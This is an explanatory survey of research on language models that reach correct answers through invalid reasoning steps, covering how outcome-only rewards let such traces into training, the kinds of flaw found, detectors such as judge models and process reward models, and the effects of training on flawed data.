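# Can Data Augmentation and Targeted Fine-Tuning Correct Models That Are Right for the Wrong Reasons?

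## Correct answers reached by invalid steps, and how they enter training

Large language models usually work through a mathematics or science problem in writing before they give an answer. Researchers call these written steps a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Sometimes the final answer is right although a step in the trace is wrong. For example, a model asked for the average of 4 and 4 might multiply the two numbers and take the square root of 16, which gives the correct answer, 4. The method is invalid because it also gives 4 for 2 and 8, whose average is 5.

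A solution like this is a flawed correct solution, which papers also call a "false positive" or "flawed positive". Developers often choose the solutions a model learns from by checking only the final answer. The square-root trace passes that check, and the model then learns to write more traces like it. Data augmentation (adding examples to the training set) and targeted fine-tuning (further training aimed at a particular fault) are two ways to try to correct this problem.

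*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a flawed solution. Given a question with true answer a and a trace of n steps, x₁ to xₙ, that ends in a predicted answer â, the solution is flawed if â = a and at least one step xₜ is logically invalid. An unusual method does not make a solution flawed if every step is valid.

The definition covers what the model writes, which may differ from the computation that produces its answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a small model's traces short at successive points and measured how much its answer changed, both before and after training that rewarded correct answers only.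 On 19 of 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the trace after training. So a trace with no invalid step is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems, and correcting the text may not change the underlying computation.

### The two training routes

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then train it further on problems, mostly by two methods.

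Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on problems paired with example solutions, adjusting its weights to make each token of the solution more probable. People can write these solutions, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method, called outcome filtering, is to have a model write many solutions and keep those whose final answer matches the known one.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early and influential method for training a model on its own reasoning. They showed a model about ten worked examples, had it attempt every problem in a dataset, discarded the attempts with wrong answers and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. Then they repeated the loop, using the improved model to write the next batch. They openly assume that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning which leads to a wrong one. That is surely true on average,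 but the method also keeps individual traces that reach the correct answer by luck, and Zelikman and colleagues left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem.

Their loop had a second way to let in bad steps. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and then removed the hint before training, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. Checking the final answer is a much weaker test of this reasoning, because the model can copy the answer it was given even when its steps don't support it.

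The mathematics shows why a bad step in a kept trace does as well as a good one. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates a reinforcement-learning objective whose gradient, for each sampled trace r and answer ŷ to a problem x, is

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)

The first factor is 1 if the answer matches the true answer y and 0 otherwise. The second is the direction in which to move the weights to make the whole trace, including the answer, more probable. The first factor applies equally to every step in the trace, so the expression does not distinguish one step from another.

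The other route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, an automatic check scores each complete attempt (a "rollout"), and training updates the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model generates a group of rollouts for each problem. Each rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

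Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group reach the right answer. Each of the four gets an advantage of +1, including any that contain an invalid step, and each of the others gets −1. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is about +2.6. Training therefore reinforces a lone success on a hard problem much more strongly than a routine one, whether or not its steps are valid. This is a concern because *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared correct-answer rollouts across problems and found worse reasoning on problems that the model had seldom solved at the start of training.

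*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two routes, filtered fine-tuning and GRPO, using the same answer check on a synthetic counting task with a four-billion-parameter model. The check was a short program that looked for the last integer on an answer line, then for one in a box, and then for the last integer anywhere in the text, stopping at the first it found. For the filtering route, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions to each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty and kept 7,961 of the 19,200. Only 595 of the solutions kept came from hard problems. Fine-tuning used only these successes, while GRPO also learned from failures and scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on test problems. On the mixed set, 85% of GRPO's gain over the untrained model came from hard problems.

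Chaudhry scored only the answers, so the experiment does not show how training affected the reasoning steps. It does suggest that outcome filtering and reinforcement learning carry different risks. Outcome filtering draws mainly on easy problems, where a correct answer is better evidence of valid reasoning, while reinforcement learning gets much of its benefit from hard ones. This inference rests on one artificial task and one small model, and is worth testing directly.

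Developers commonly use both routes in sequence. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon researchers that begins with supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples from 17 public datasets. Several of those datasets contain traces by other models, such as DeepSeek-R1. The team used the responses as released, and the validators they describe check formatting and the order of turns. Next comes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where 83.5% of the prompts ask for a boxed answer, which the system matches against a short reference answer. The team put this stage early because they regard its reward as one of the hardest to game. That is reasonable for the answer itself, since comparing two short strings will rarely pass a wrong number, but the comparison doesn't cover the steps that led to the answer.

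### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Both routes, as described so far, use outcome supervision, in which the training signal depends only on the final result. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural-language task.

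Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome-supervised version learned through the STaR loop, from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process supervision because the target includes every step. The two versions had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. Human annotators checked right-answer solutions to 200 problems per model, looking for the first major mistake. They found one in 19.8% of the outcome-supervised version's solutions and 11.4% of the other's.

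One of the flawed solutions answers a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model works out six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubles the six and answers 12. The arithmetic is correct, but the quoted statement makes no sense. A strict reader would fail the solution, but a lenient one might not, and the annotators disagreed a good deal. Counting only solutions that both annotators objected to would lower the 19.8% figure to 7.9%, while counting those that either objected to would raise it to 31.7%. For the imitation-trained version, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. Because the ranges overlap, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

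Uesato and colleagues also reported that the share of right-answer solutions with a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Process supervision explains only part of this drop, though people often credit it with all of it. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger Google model that was given worked examples in its prompt but not fine-tuned on the task. The 3.4% comes from a system trained first on human-written solutions and then against a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The reward model had learned from final answers alone, and it also picked the best of 96 attempts at test time.

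Although the scorer learned from answers, its step-by-step verdicts matched human labels on 85% of steps and the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. This may explain why it improved the steps. The team suspects that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally, but warns that this may not carry over to other subjects.

Outcome supervision was much cheaper because it needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question, while a full written solution needed hundreds. Since answer accuracy was about equal, a developer who cared only about answers had little reason to pay for written steps.

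A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) cast some doubt on that calculation. Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and collected 800,000 human judgements of single steps to train a process reward model, which scores each step. They compared it with a reward model trained on final answers by having each choose the best from a large pool of attempts at every test problem. The process reward model did clearly better, and its choices were right on 78.2% of the problems. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to retrain the model that wrote the solutions.

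The two teams also disagree about how much correct answers reached by flawed steps matter in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues thought the problem would be mild there because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues suspected that the problem is, if anything, worse in MATH than in other domains. The datasets' difference in difficulty may explain some of this disagreement, since grade-school problems leave less room to reach the right answer after a wrong step.

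### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified these invalid steps. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition and benchmark problems from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and revised the list. Mistakes that the model corrected along the way did not count.

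| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the two 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Finds n² + n even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and declares it even for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | After several confused lines, writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
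| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the largest-area case happens to be so | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 where x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The averages example at the start is a numerical coincidence. A subtler one in the study involves a point that goes through a three-part transformation six times, and the model has to find the starting point from the final one. The model mistook each part for a whole transformation, so it undid only two of the six. Its answer was still correct because applying this transformation twice happens to return any point to where it was.

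One solution can contain several flaws. When asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two guesses that failed, then gave the correct pair without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1 and made an algebra error in its argument that no other pair would work.

Some of these errors are much more serious than others. When an otherwise good solution fails to check that x is not zero, adding one line often fixes it. A miracle step can't be repaired this way because the solution has no derivation to fix.

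### Stating the answer with no reasoning

To find out where a correct answer comes from when the derivation has failed, Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce it without any reasoning. They had the model output a final answer directly and used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point, to list its top 64 candidates. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems where its solution had other kinds of flaws.

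They suspect memorisation. Some of these questions and their answers may have been in the model's original training data, so it can recall an answer without being able to derive it. They argue for this mostly by ruling out other explanations. The problems are not easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt even with reasoning. Random guessing is also unlikely to succeed. Answers on AIME, an American competition, range from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model did comparably well on OlympiadBench, another of the sets, where answers include formulas and functions, which are harder to guess.

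The argument makes memorisation plausible but doesn't prove it. Sixty-four candidates is a generous number, and for an AIME problem with the answer 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a good estimate than a memory. The 83% may also rest on few problems, since the annotators counted only 21 miracle steps. Mang and colleagues describe the link as correlational. Repeating the probe on problems written after the model's training would be a cleaner test. Wherever the answer comes from, rewarding only the final answer strengthens the habit of jumping to it, so the team tried a reward that scores the whole solution against a rubric.

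### The leading models of 2025

Models larger than the four-billion-parameter one also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four of the leading models of the time and had people read the solutions. The reasoning was flawed for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude-4-Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

These figures are weak evidence of how often the models go wrong in ordinary use, because the team chose the questions to provoke the flaw. A question qualified only if the small model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and had used flawed reasoning every time it did. Each leading model had only one try per question. o4-mini tends to write very terse solutions, so it may have lost marks for steps that it merely left out.

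The test does show that stronger models make the same sorts of mistake. In a geometry problem with four points on a line, every model overlooked the different orders in which the points could lie. On another problem, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero, the most common flaw in the small model's list. Newer models also reach correct answers by invalid steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers relied on an invalid shortcut. Its definition is wider, though, and includes numerical searches where the problem called for a derivation.

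## Finding and counting invalid steps behind correct answers

Developers have to find solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning before they can remove, repair or penalise them. The available detectors are human annotators, programs that recompute the arithmetic, judge models (language models that decide whether a solution's reasoning is valid) and process reward models.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. Its recall is the share of flawed solutions it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of valid solutions it flags. Papers often report precision, the share of flagged solutions that are flawed. Precision depends on both rates and on how common flaws are in the test set, so a detector that is precise on one set may not be on another.

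### Human annotators

Researchers usually test the other detectors against the verdicts of human annotators, who read the problem and the solution and decide whether the steps hold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, told annotators to fail a solution with a correct answer if it contained a jump in reasoning, a logical error, a calculation error or a conceptual error. The annotators could overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer, and they passed solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake.

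Wang and colleagues give very different examples. On one competition problem, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven headed steps describing what it would calculate, calculated nothing, and gave the correct answer, 245. Qwen2.5-Math-7B misread the definition of an enormous power tower but still got the last digit right, because it is 6 under either reading. On another problem, it calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, 3.

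The cube-root case points to a difficulty in the instructions. If the final answer is right, no error has affected it in the end, so annotators have to decide for themselves which errors are minor. The annotators in Uesato and colleagues' study often disagreed about such cases. Ren and colleagues had 21 subject experts label 300 solutions, but only one expert labelled each, so the labels do not show how often two experts would agree.

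Newer reasoning models add another problem because they write out long thinking and then a short answer section. Wang and colleagues' annotators read only the answer section. For one such model, they found errors in 2 of 69 solutions with correct final answers, and in both cases the preceding thinking was correct. But many of the other answer sections left out so much that the annotators had trouble checking them, so 2 in 69 is not a reliable estimate of how many solutions were flawed.

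### Recomputing the arithmetic

A much easier check is to have a program find every equation in a solution and test whether it is true. The reference solutions in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, make the equations simple to find because they put each calculation between double angle brackets. The program returns a list of false equations and would catch the cube-root slip.

Recomputation would miss most of the other flaws described so far. The equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true, all the arithmetic in the face-mask solution is correct, and Llama's seven steps contain no equations to check. Most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues counted were logical errors, which recomputation can detect only when they also produce a false equation.

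Formal proof extends this idea: in a language such as Lean, a computer checks every inference as well as the arithmetic. But someone must first translate the problem and the solution into that language, and most of the reasoning traces developers train on are in ordinary prose.

### Judge models and the VAIR dataset

A judge model takes the problem and the solution, sometimes with the true answer, and returns a verdict. Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on 453 solutions and found that none detected flaws well. Newer models do better, but they still have a marked weakness when the final answer is right.

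Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured this weakness with a dataset called VAIR, for Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning. They started with problems that had valid solutions and broke them in four ways, each of which kept the original answer:

- Missing premises (258 cases): they deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution relies on information that the problem no longer gives.
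- Shuffled reasoning (259): they put the steps in random order, so some steps use results that come later.
- Missing reasoning (228): they removed an essential step.
- Circular reasoning (256): they had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the solution so that it asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.

The team checked these cases by hand. They then asked nine reasoning models to grade each solution from 0 to 3, and counted any grade below 3 as spotting the flaw. The instructions included a shuffled solution that earned 1 and a solution with an invented premise that earned 0, so the models had been told these faults were serious.

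Three control tasks help to explain a low score. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the valid solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. On VAIR, OpenAI's o1 spotted 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT 5 spotted 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, spotted 83.4%.

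Gemini had written the wrong-answer solutions, so models might have recognized them by their style. The team made 240 more in the style of the original solutions, and five models still marked down between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

The models were good at spotting circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The broken solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40 and states that the stops are 25 miles apart without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 gave it credit on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction internally. This leniency is worrying because the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found in models' own solutions also leave out a derivation.

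Some of the low scores may reflect different grading standards. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a shuffled solution and described the order as "not ideal", and some teachers would agree. The models were wrong under the stricter rubric, but shuffling a solution that includes every calculation is a milder fault than omitting a derivation.

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults on grade-school problems. The adults solved 80.8% of the problems and spotted 74.5% of the VAIR flaws, a much smaller gap than most of the models showed. The comparison is imperfect because the models' set also included harder competition problems, and because the adults marked down 17% of the valid solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. The adults also did little better than chance at spotting missing steps.

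### Why comparing answers fails here

A judge that solves the problem itself and passes any solution with a matching answer will score very well on a mixture of right and wrong answers, because it rejects wrong answers whenever it can solve the problem. But outcome filtering leaves only solutions with the right answer, and the judge will pass all of these, including the flawed ones, whenever it can solve the problem. Improving its problem-solving therefore only makes it pass flawed solutions more consistently.

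Sun and colleagues found signs of this habit in the judges' reasoning traces. On a substantial share of VAIR solutions, the judge solved the problem itself and then confirmed that the answer matched. Other judges went through the steps but missed the flaw or tried to justify it. The exact proportions are uncertain because another model classified the traces, and it agreed with human labels only about 74% of the time.

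GPT 6 Astra excused one invalid solution to a problem in which Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that he has 20 trucks. The model gave it full marks and credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote this equation. That is true, but the case is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the solution does state in words that 20 and its double make 60, which confirms the answer without deriving it.

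Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on four models whose internal workings the team could alter. The team took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its network computes) at the altered answer and inserted them while the model read the original solution. The text still had the right answer, but the model now processed it as a wrong one. This changed 52.2% to 85.6% of the verdicts to "invalid", depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text itself had a similar effect.

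This technique, called causal patching, shows that the right answer helps cause the mistaken verdict. It doesn't show that the models would otherwise have found the original flaw, because a solution with the wrong final number contains a new error, and a model can correctly reject it for that error.

When a model accepts a flawed solution, its activations don't seem to encode the correct verdict either. The team trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to separate valid from flawed solutions. The classifier was 89% accurate in cases the model itself had judged correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions the model had accepted as valid.

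The same weakness appears with naturally occurring errors. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on 400 model-written competition solutions in which people had marked a reasoning error. Gemini detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right.

The main study used schoolchildren's work. For (−8) − (−5), a child might take 5 from 8 and make the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Gemini caught 84% of such cases, compared with 57% for a small model the researchers fine-tuned for the task. The prompt made a large difference, since Gemini caught only 59% with one from earlier research.

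### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. A common rule is to reject the solution if any step scores below 0.5. Sun and colleagues found much the same weakness in these models, even though they are trained specifically to check steps.

| Grader | Valid solutions passed | Wrong-answer solutions flagged | VAIR solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
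| People (grade-school problems only) | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Nine reasoning models | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.3% | 93.8% | 67.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B performed best on VAIR among four specialised judgment models, three of which were process reward models. The weakest model flagged 41.6% of flawed solutions. For missing steps, the four models' detection rates ranged from 18% to 49%. When the Qwen model failed to flag a flawed solution, the lowest score it gave any step in that solution averaged above 0.8, about the same as for a valid solution.

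Sun and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. A process reward model may give too little weight to what came before a step, and most steps in a VAIR solution are true when read alone. Its training labels may also be unreliable, because they often come from a model that continues the solution from a given step and may fill the gap itself. Missing reasoning is also hard to detect because a process reward model scores only the written steps, and the faulty one is not among them.

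### Training a detector to locate the error

Ding and colleagues needed a detector fast enough to use during reinforcement learning, where it reduces the reward for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They first built a test, FlawedPositiveBench, from the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, an existing collection of model-written solutions with labelled errors. Checking the final answer doesn't help a detector on this test, because every solution has the right one.

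Small models tended to flag too many solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct, partly because it flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. The larger Qwen3-32B caught 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of its flags were correct, but it was too slow for the purpose.

The team therefore used the large model to teach the small one. Models of various sizes answered about 17,000 mathematics questions, and the team kept solutions with the right answer. Qwen3-32B then looked for the first error in each solution three times, and the team kept the solution only if all three attempts pointed to the same place. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the resulting 85,000 examples by reinforcement learning, with a reward made of two terms:

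R = R_outcome + R_process

R_outcome = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 otherwise

R_process = −|t̂ − t\*| / n if the verdict and the label are both "flawed", and 0 otherwise

Here t\* is the position of the first error, t̂ is the position the detector predicts, and n is the number of steps. For a ten-step solution whose first error is in step 4, the detector scores 1 for predicting step 4, 0.7 for predicting step 7, and −1 for classifying the solution as valid.

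The second term is needed because a detector can guess "flawed" or "valid" without finding anything. Rewarding only the verdict would train the detector to be right for the wrong reasons, which is the problem it is meant to detect.

The trained detector reached 91.4% recall and 87.5% precision, slightly better than its teacher on both. The filtering probably helped by removing inconsistent labels, but it may also have removed the hardest cases, where the teacher's labels were most likely to conflict.

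These scores don't hold for every kind of flaw. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 83.5% of the flawed solutions in FlawedPositiveBench but only 67.8% of those in VAIR. FlawedPositiveBench contains mistakes that models made when solving problems, while much of VAIR consists of correct steps with something missing or out of place. A developer choosing a detector should test it on the kinds of flaw that the solving model produces.

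### Pass@N and its verified versions

Researchers often let a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@N is the proportion of problems for which at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer. Verified Pass@N and chain-of-thought Pass@K (CoT-Pass@K) are stricter, counting a problem only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and valid reasoning. K, like N, is the number of attempts. With a single attempt, both stricter measures equal verified accuracy.

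Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem, of which c have the right answer and v also have valid reasoning. The chance that a random selection of K attempts contains a success is

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − v, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten attempts, three right answers and one valid solution, Pass@5 is 91.7% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

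Flawed solutions distort Pass@N more as N grows, because a problem counts as solved if any one attempt reaches the correct answer. If a model can't solve a problem validly but reaches the answer by a flawed route 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of passing with 256 attempts.

Wang and colleagues saw this effect on AIME, an American math competition. They compared Pass@N with best-of-N, in which a reward model picks one of the N attempts. Pass@N was far ahead when solutions were judged by their answers, which suggests that a better selection method would recover many more correct solutions. The gap shrank considerably once annotators removed the flawed solutions.

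### How common flawed solutions are

Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge three models' solutions to a large set of mathematics questions, and estimated that 20% to 40% of the correct answers came from flawed solutions. In human checks by Wang and colleagues, this share rose with problem difficulty and was higher for general-purpose models than for mathematical ones. Even the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B. Sampling more solutions and picking the best raised accuracy but did not remove the gap between correct answers and valid solutions.

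In one of their comparisons, excluding flawed solutions changes which model ranks higher. They ran two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 AIME problems, choosing the best of 256 attempts at each. A version that other researchers had trained with an answer-only reward got 27 problems right (30.0%), but 7 of those solutions were flawed (25.9%). The standard version got 25 right (27.8%), with 4 flawed (16.0%). The first version leads by two problems on answers and trails by one on valid solutions. These gaps are too small to say that either version is better.

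The answer format also seems to affect how often correct answers come from unreliable reasoning. Ding and colleagues had people check 20 correct-answer solutions per test from a 32-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its final answers. They found unreliable reasoning in 4 solutions on AIME 2024, 1 on AIME 2025 and 10 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so a guess is often correct.

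Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern for shortcuts, which they flagged in 16% of solutions on a physics test and 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They suggest the rates differ because whole-number answers are easier to search for than formulas. The rate also rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These three rates count all solutions, not only those with the right answer.

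These rates don't measure the share of correct answers reached through invalid steps, because a numerical search can count as a shortcut even if every step in it is valid. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes.

Their version of verified accuracy, which excludes right answers reached by shortcuts, also changes the models' ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest answer accuracy, 48.1%, followed by Kimi-K3 with 46.9%. With shortcut answers excluded, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7%, Gemini-3.1-Pro had 40.4% and GPT-5.5 fell to 38.0%.

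### What a detector's errors do to the count

Most of these rates come from imperfect detectors, and the same detector error rates can have very different effects. For example, a detector run on 1,000 solutions with correct answers might catch 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 10% of the valid ones.

| | 30% flawed | 3% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions caught | 240 of 300 | 24 of 30 |
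| Valid solutions flagged | 70 of 700 | 97 of 970 |
| Total flags | 310 | 121 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77.4% | 19.8% |
| Flawed share after removing flagged solutions | 8.7% | 0.7% |

In the first case, the flags suggest a flawed share of 31%, which is almost right because the false alarms nearly cancel out the misses. In the second, they suggest 12.1%, four times the true figure. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

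true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Whether the second column is acceptable depends on how the flagged solutions are used. A developer with plenty of solutions can discard 97 valid ones and still have enough. Penalising the flagged solutions in training would be harder to justify, since four out of five penalties would fall on valid reasoning.

The correction casts doubt on Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are lower bounds. They base it on the error rates of their panel of judge models, which missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. With those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever the true share of solutions with shortcuts is below about 30%. The reported 21.0% for GPT-5.5's right answers would correspond to a true share of about 9%. But the panel flagged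 only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, so its false-alarm rate clearly varies with the material. The true figures could be higher or lower than the published ones.

In the tutoring study's real data, flawed reasoning behind right answers was rare, occurring in 343 (1.6%) of 20,964 responses from schoolchildren. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 6% of the sound responses, and Imran and Bulathwela calculate that it would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real case it caught. Their calculation seems to apply the 6% rate to responses with wrong answers as well. Among right answers alone, the ratio would be about 2.6, so most flags would still be wrong.

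### Valid text and the computation behind it

Even a perfect detector would judge only the text, not how much the text affects the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that Weiyan Shi and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in leading open models had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. The result may not hold for the newest commercial models, whose raw traces the companies keep private.

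Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tried to break the reasoning while leaving the answer intact. They had models give the answer first and explain it afterwards. Their method, MATCHA, then inserts random tokens into the question and replaces some of them to maximise

L = L_c − λL_a

where L_c measures how far the explanation has moved from the original, L_a does the same for the answer, and λ adjusts for their lengths. A judge model rejects any replacement that changes the meaning of the question. A second version of the method alters the model's numerical representation of the question and leaves the words alone.

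In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. A small DeepSeek model given a garbled version of the question still answered 16, but its explanation counted the 2 twice and reached 18. Jiang and colleagues found that multi-step problems and common-sense questions were more vulnerable than logic problems. Some of the altered questions also worked on GPT models not used in the search.

The experiment shows that a model can keep a right answer while its explanation stops making sense. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning traces, which come before the answer and can influence it, because MATCHA elicits the explanation after the answer and searches for the worst case.

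To find out whether a step affects the answer, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes. None of the four detectors does this. But a step that doesn't affect the answer can still do harm in training, because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write it anyway.

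## What flawed correct solutions do to a model trained on them

Training on flawed correct solutions could lower a model's answer accuracy, or it could leave accuracy unchanged but make the model's written steps valid less often. Several experiments have found surprisingly little loss of accuracy, and a few have found a gain. The evidence of damage to the steps is stronger, but fewer researchers have looked for it because answers are much easier to check.

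### Traces that end in wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on different sets of solutions to the MATH training problems and tested it on 500 other problems. It got 17% right after training on human-written solutions. After training on solutions written by a larger Gemma model, it got 23% right when the solutions had correct final answers and 19% when they had wrong ones. So training on the larger model's wrong-answer solutions worked slightly better than training on correct human ones.

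The team offers two explanations. Many wrong-answer solutions consist mostly of good steps, and text by a related model is easier to learn from because the student already assigns it high probability. To test the second explanation, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics, and accuracy rose from 17% to 20%.

They then measured how much bad reasoning the small model could tolerate in its training data. They had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the right answer.

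| Training solutions | Test answers right |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers only | 23% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |

The mix with 25% flawed solutions still beat the human-written set, but only by one percentage point, or five problems, and each figure is the best score from a training run. It scored five points lower than the same model's unmixed solutions, which are the fairer comparison. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the problems without worked examples in its prompt. Training on the 75% mix did not improve on that score, and training on the fully flawed set lowered it.

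All the thoroughly flawed solutions ended in wrong answers, so outcome filtering would have removed them. The experiment therefore doesn't test flawed correct solutions, which pass the filter. Some of those were probably in the "right answers only" set. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer solutions from the larger Gemma model and ten from a Qwen model, and judged four of the Gemma solutions and two of the Qwen solutions to be fundamentally flawed.

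One of these solutions counts the ways to choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. The model correctly finds three choices that include both mathematics courses. It then counts the same three again under "English, Algebra, and another math course" and once more under the equivalent case for Geometry, and adds 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. It never counts the choices with only one mathematics course. The total happens to be right because there are three such choices for each mathematics course, since there are as many ways to pick two of the three other courses as to pick one. With a fourth non-mathematics course, the model's method would give 12 and the right answer would be 16.

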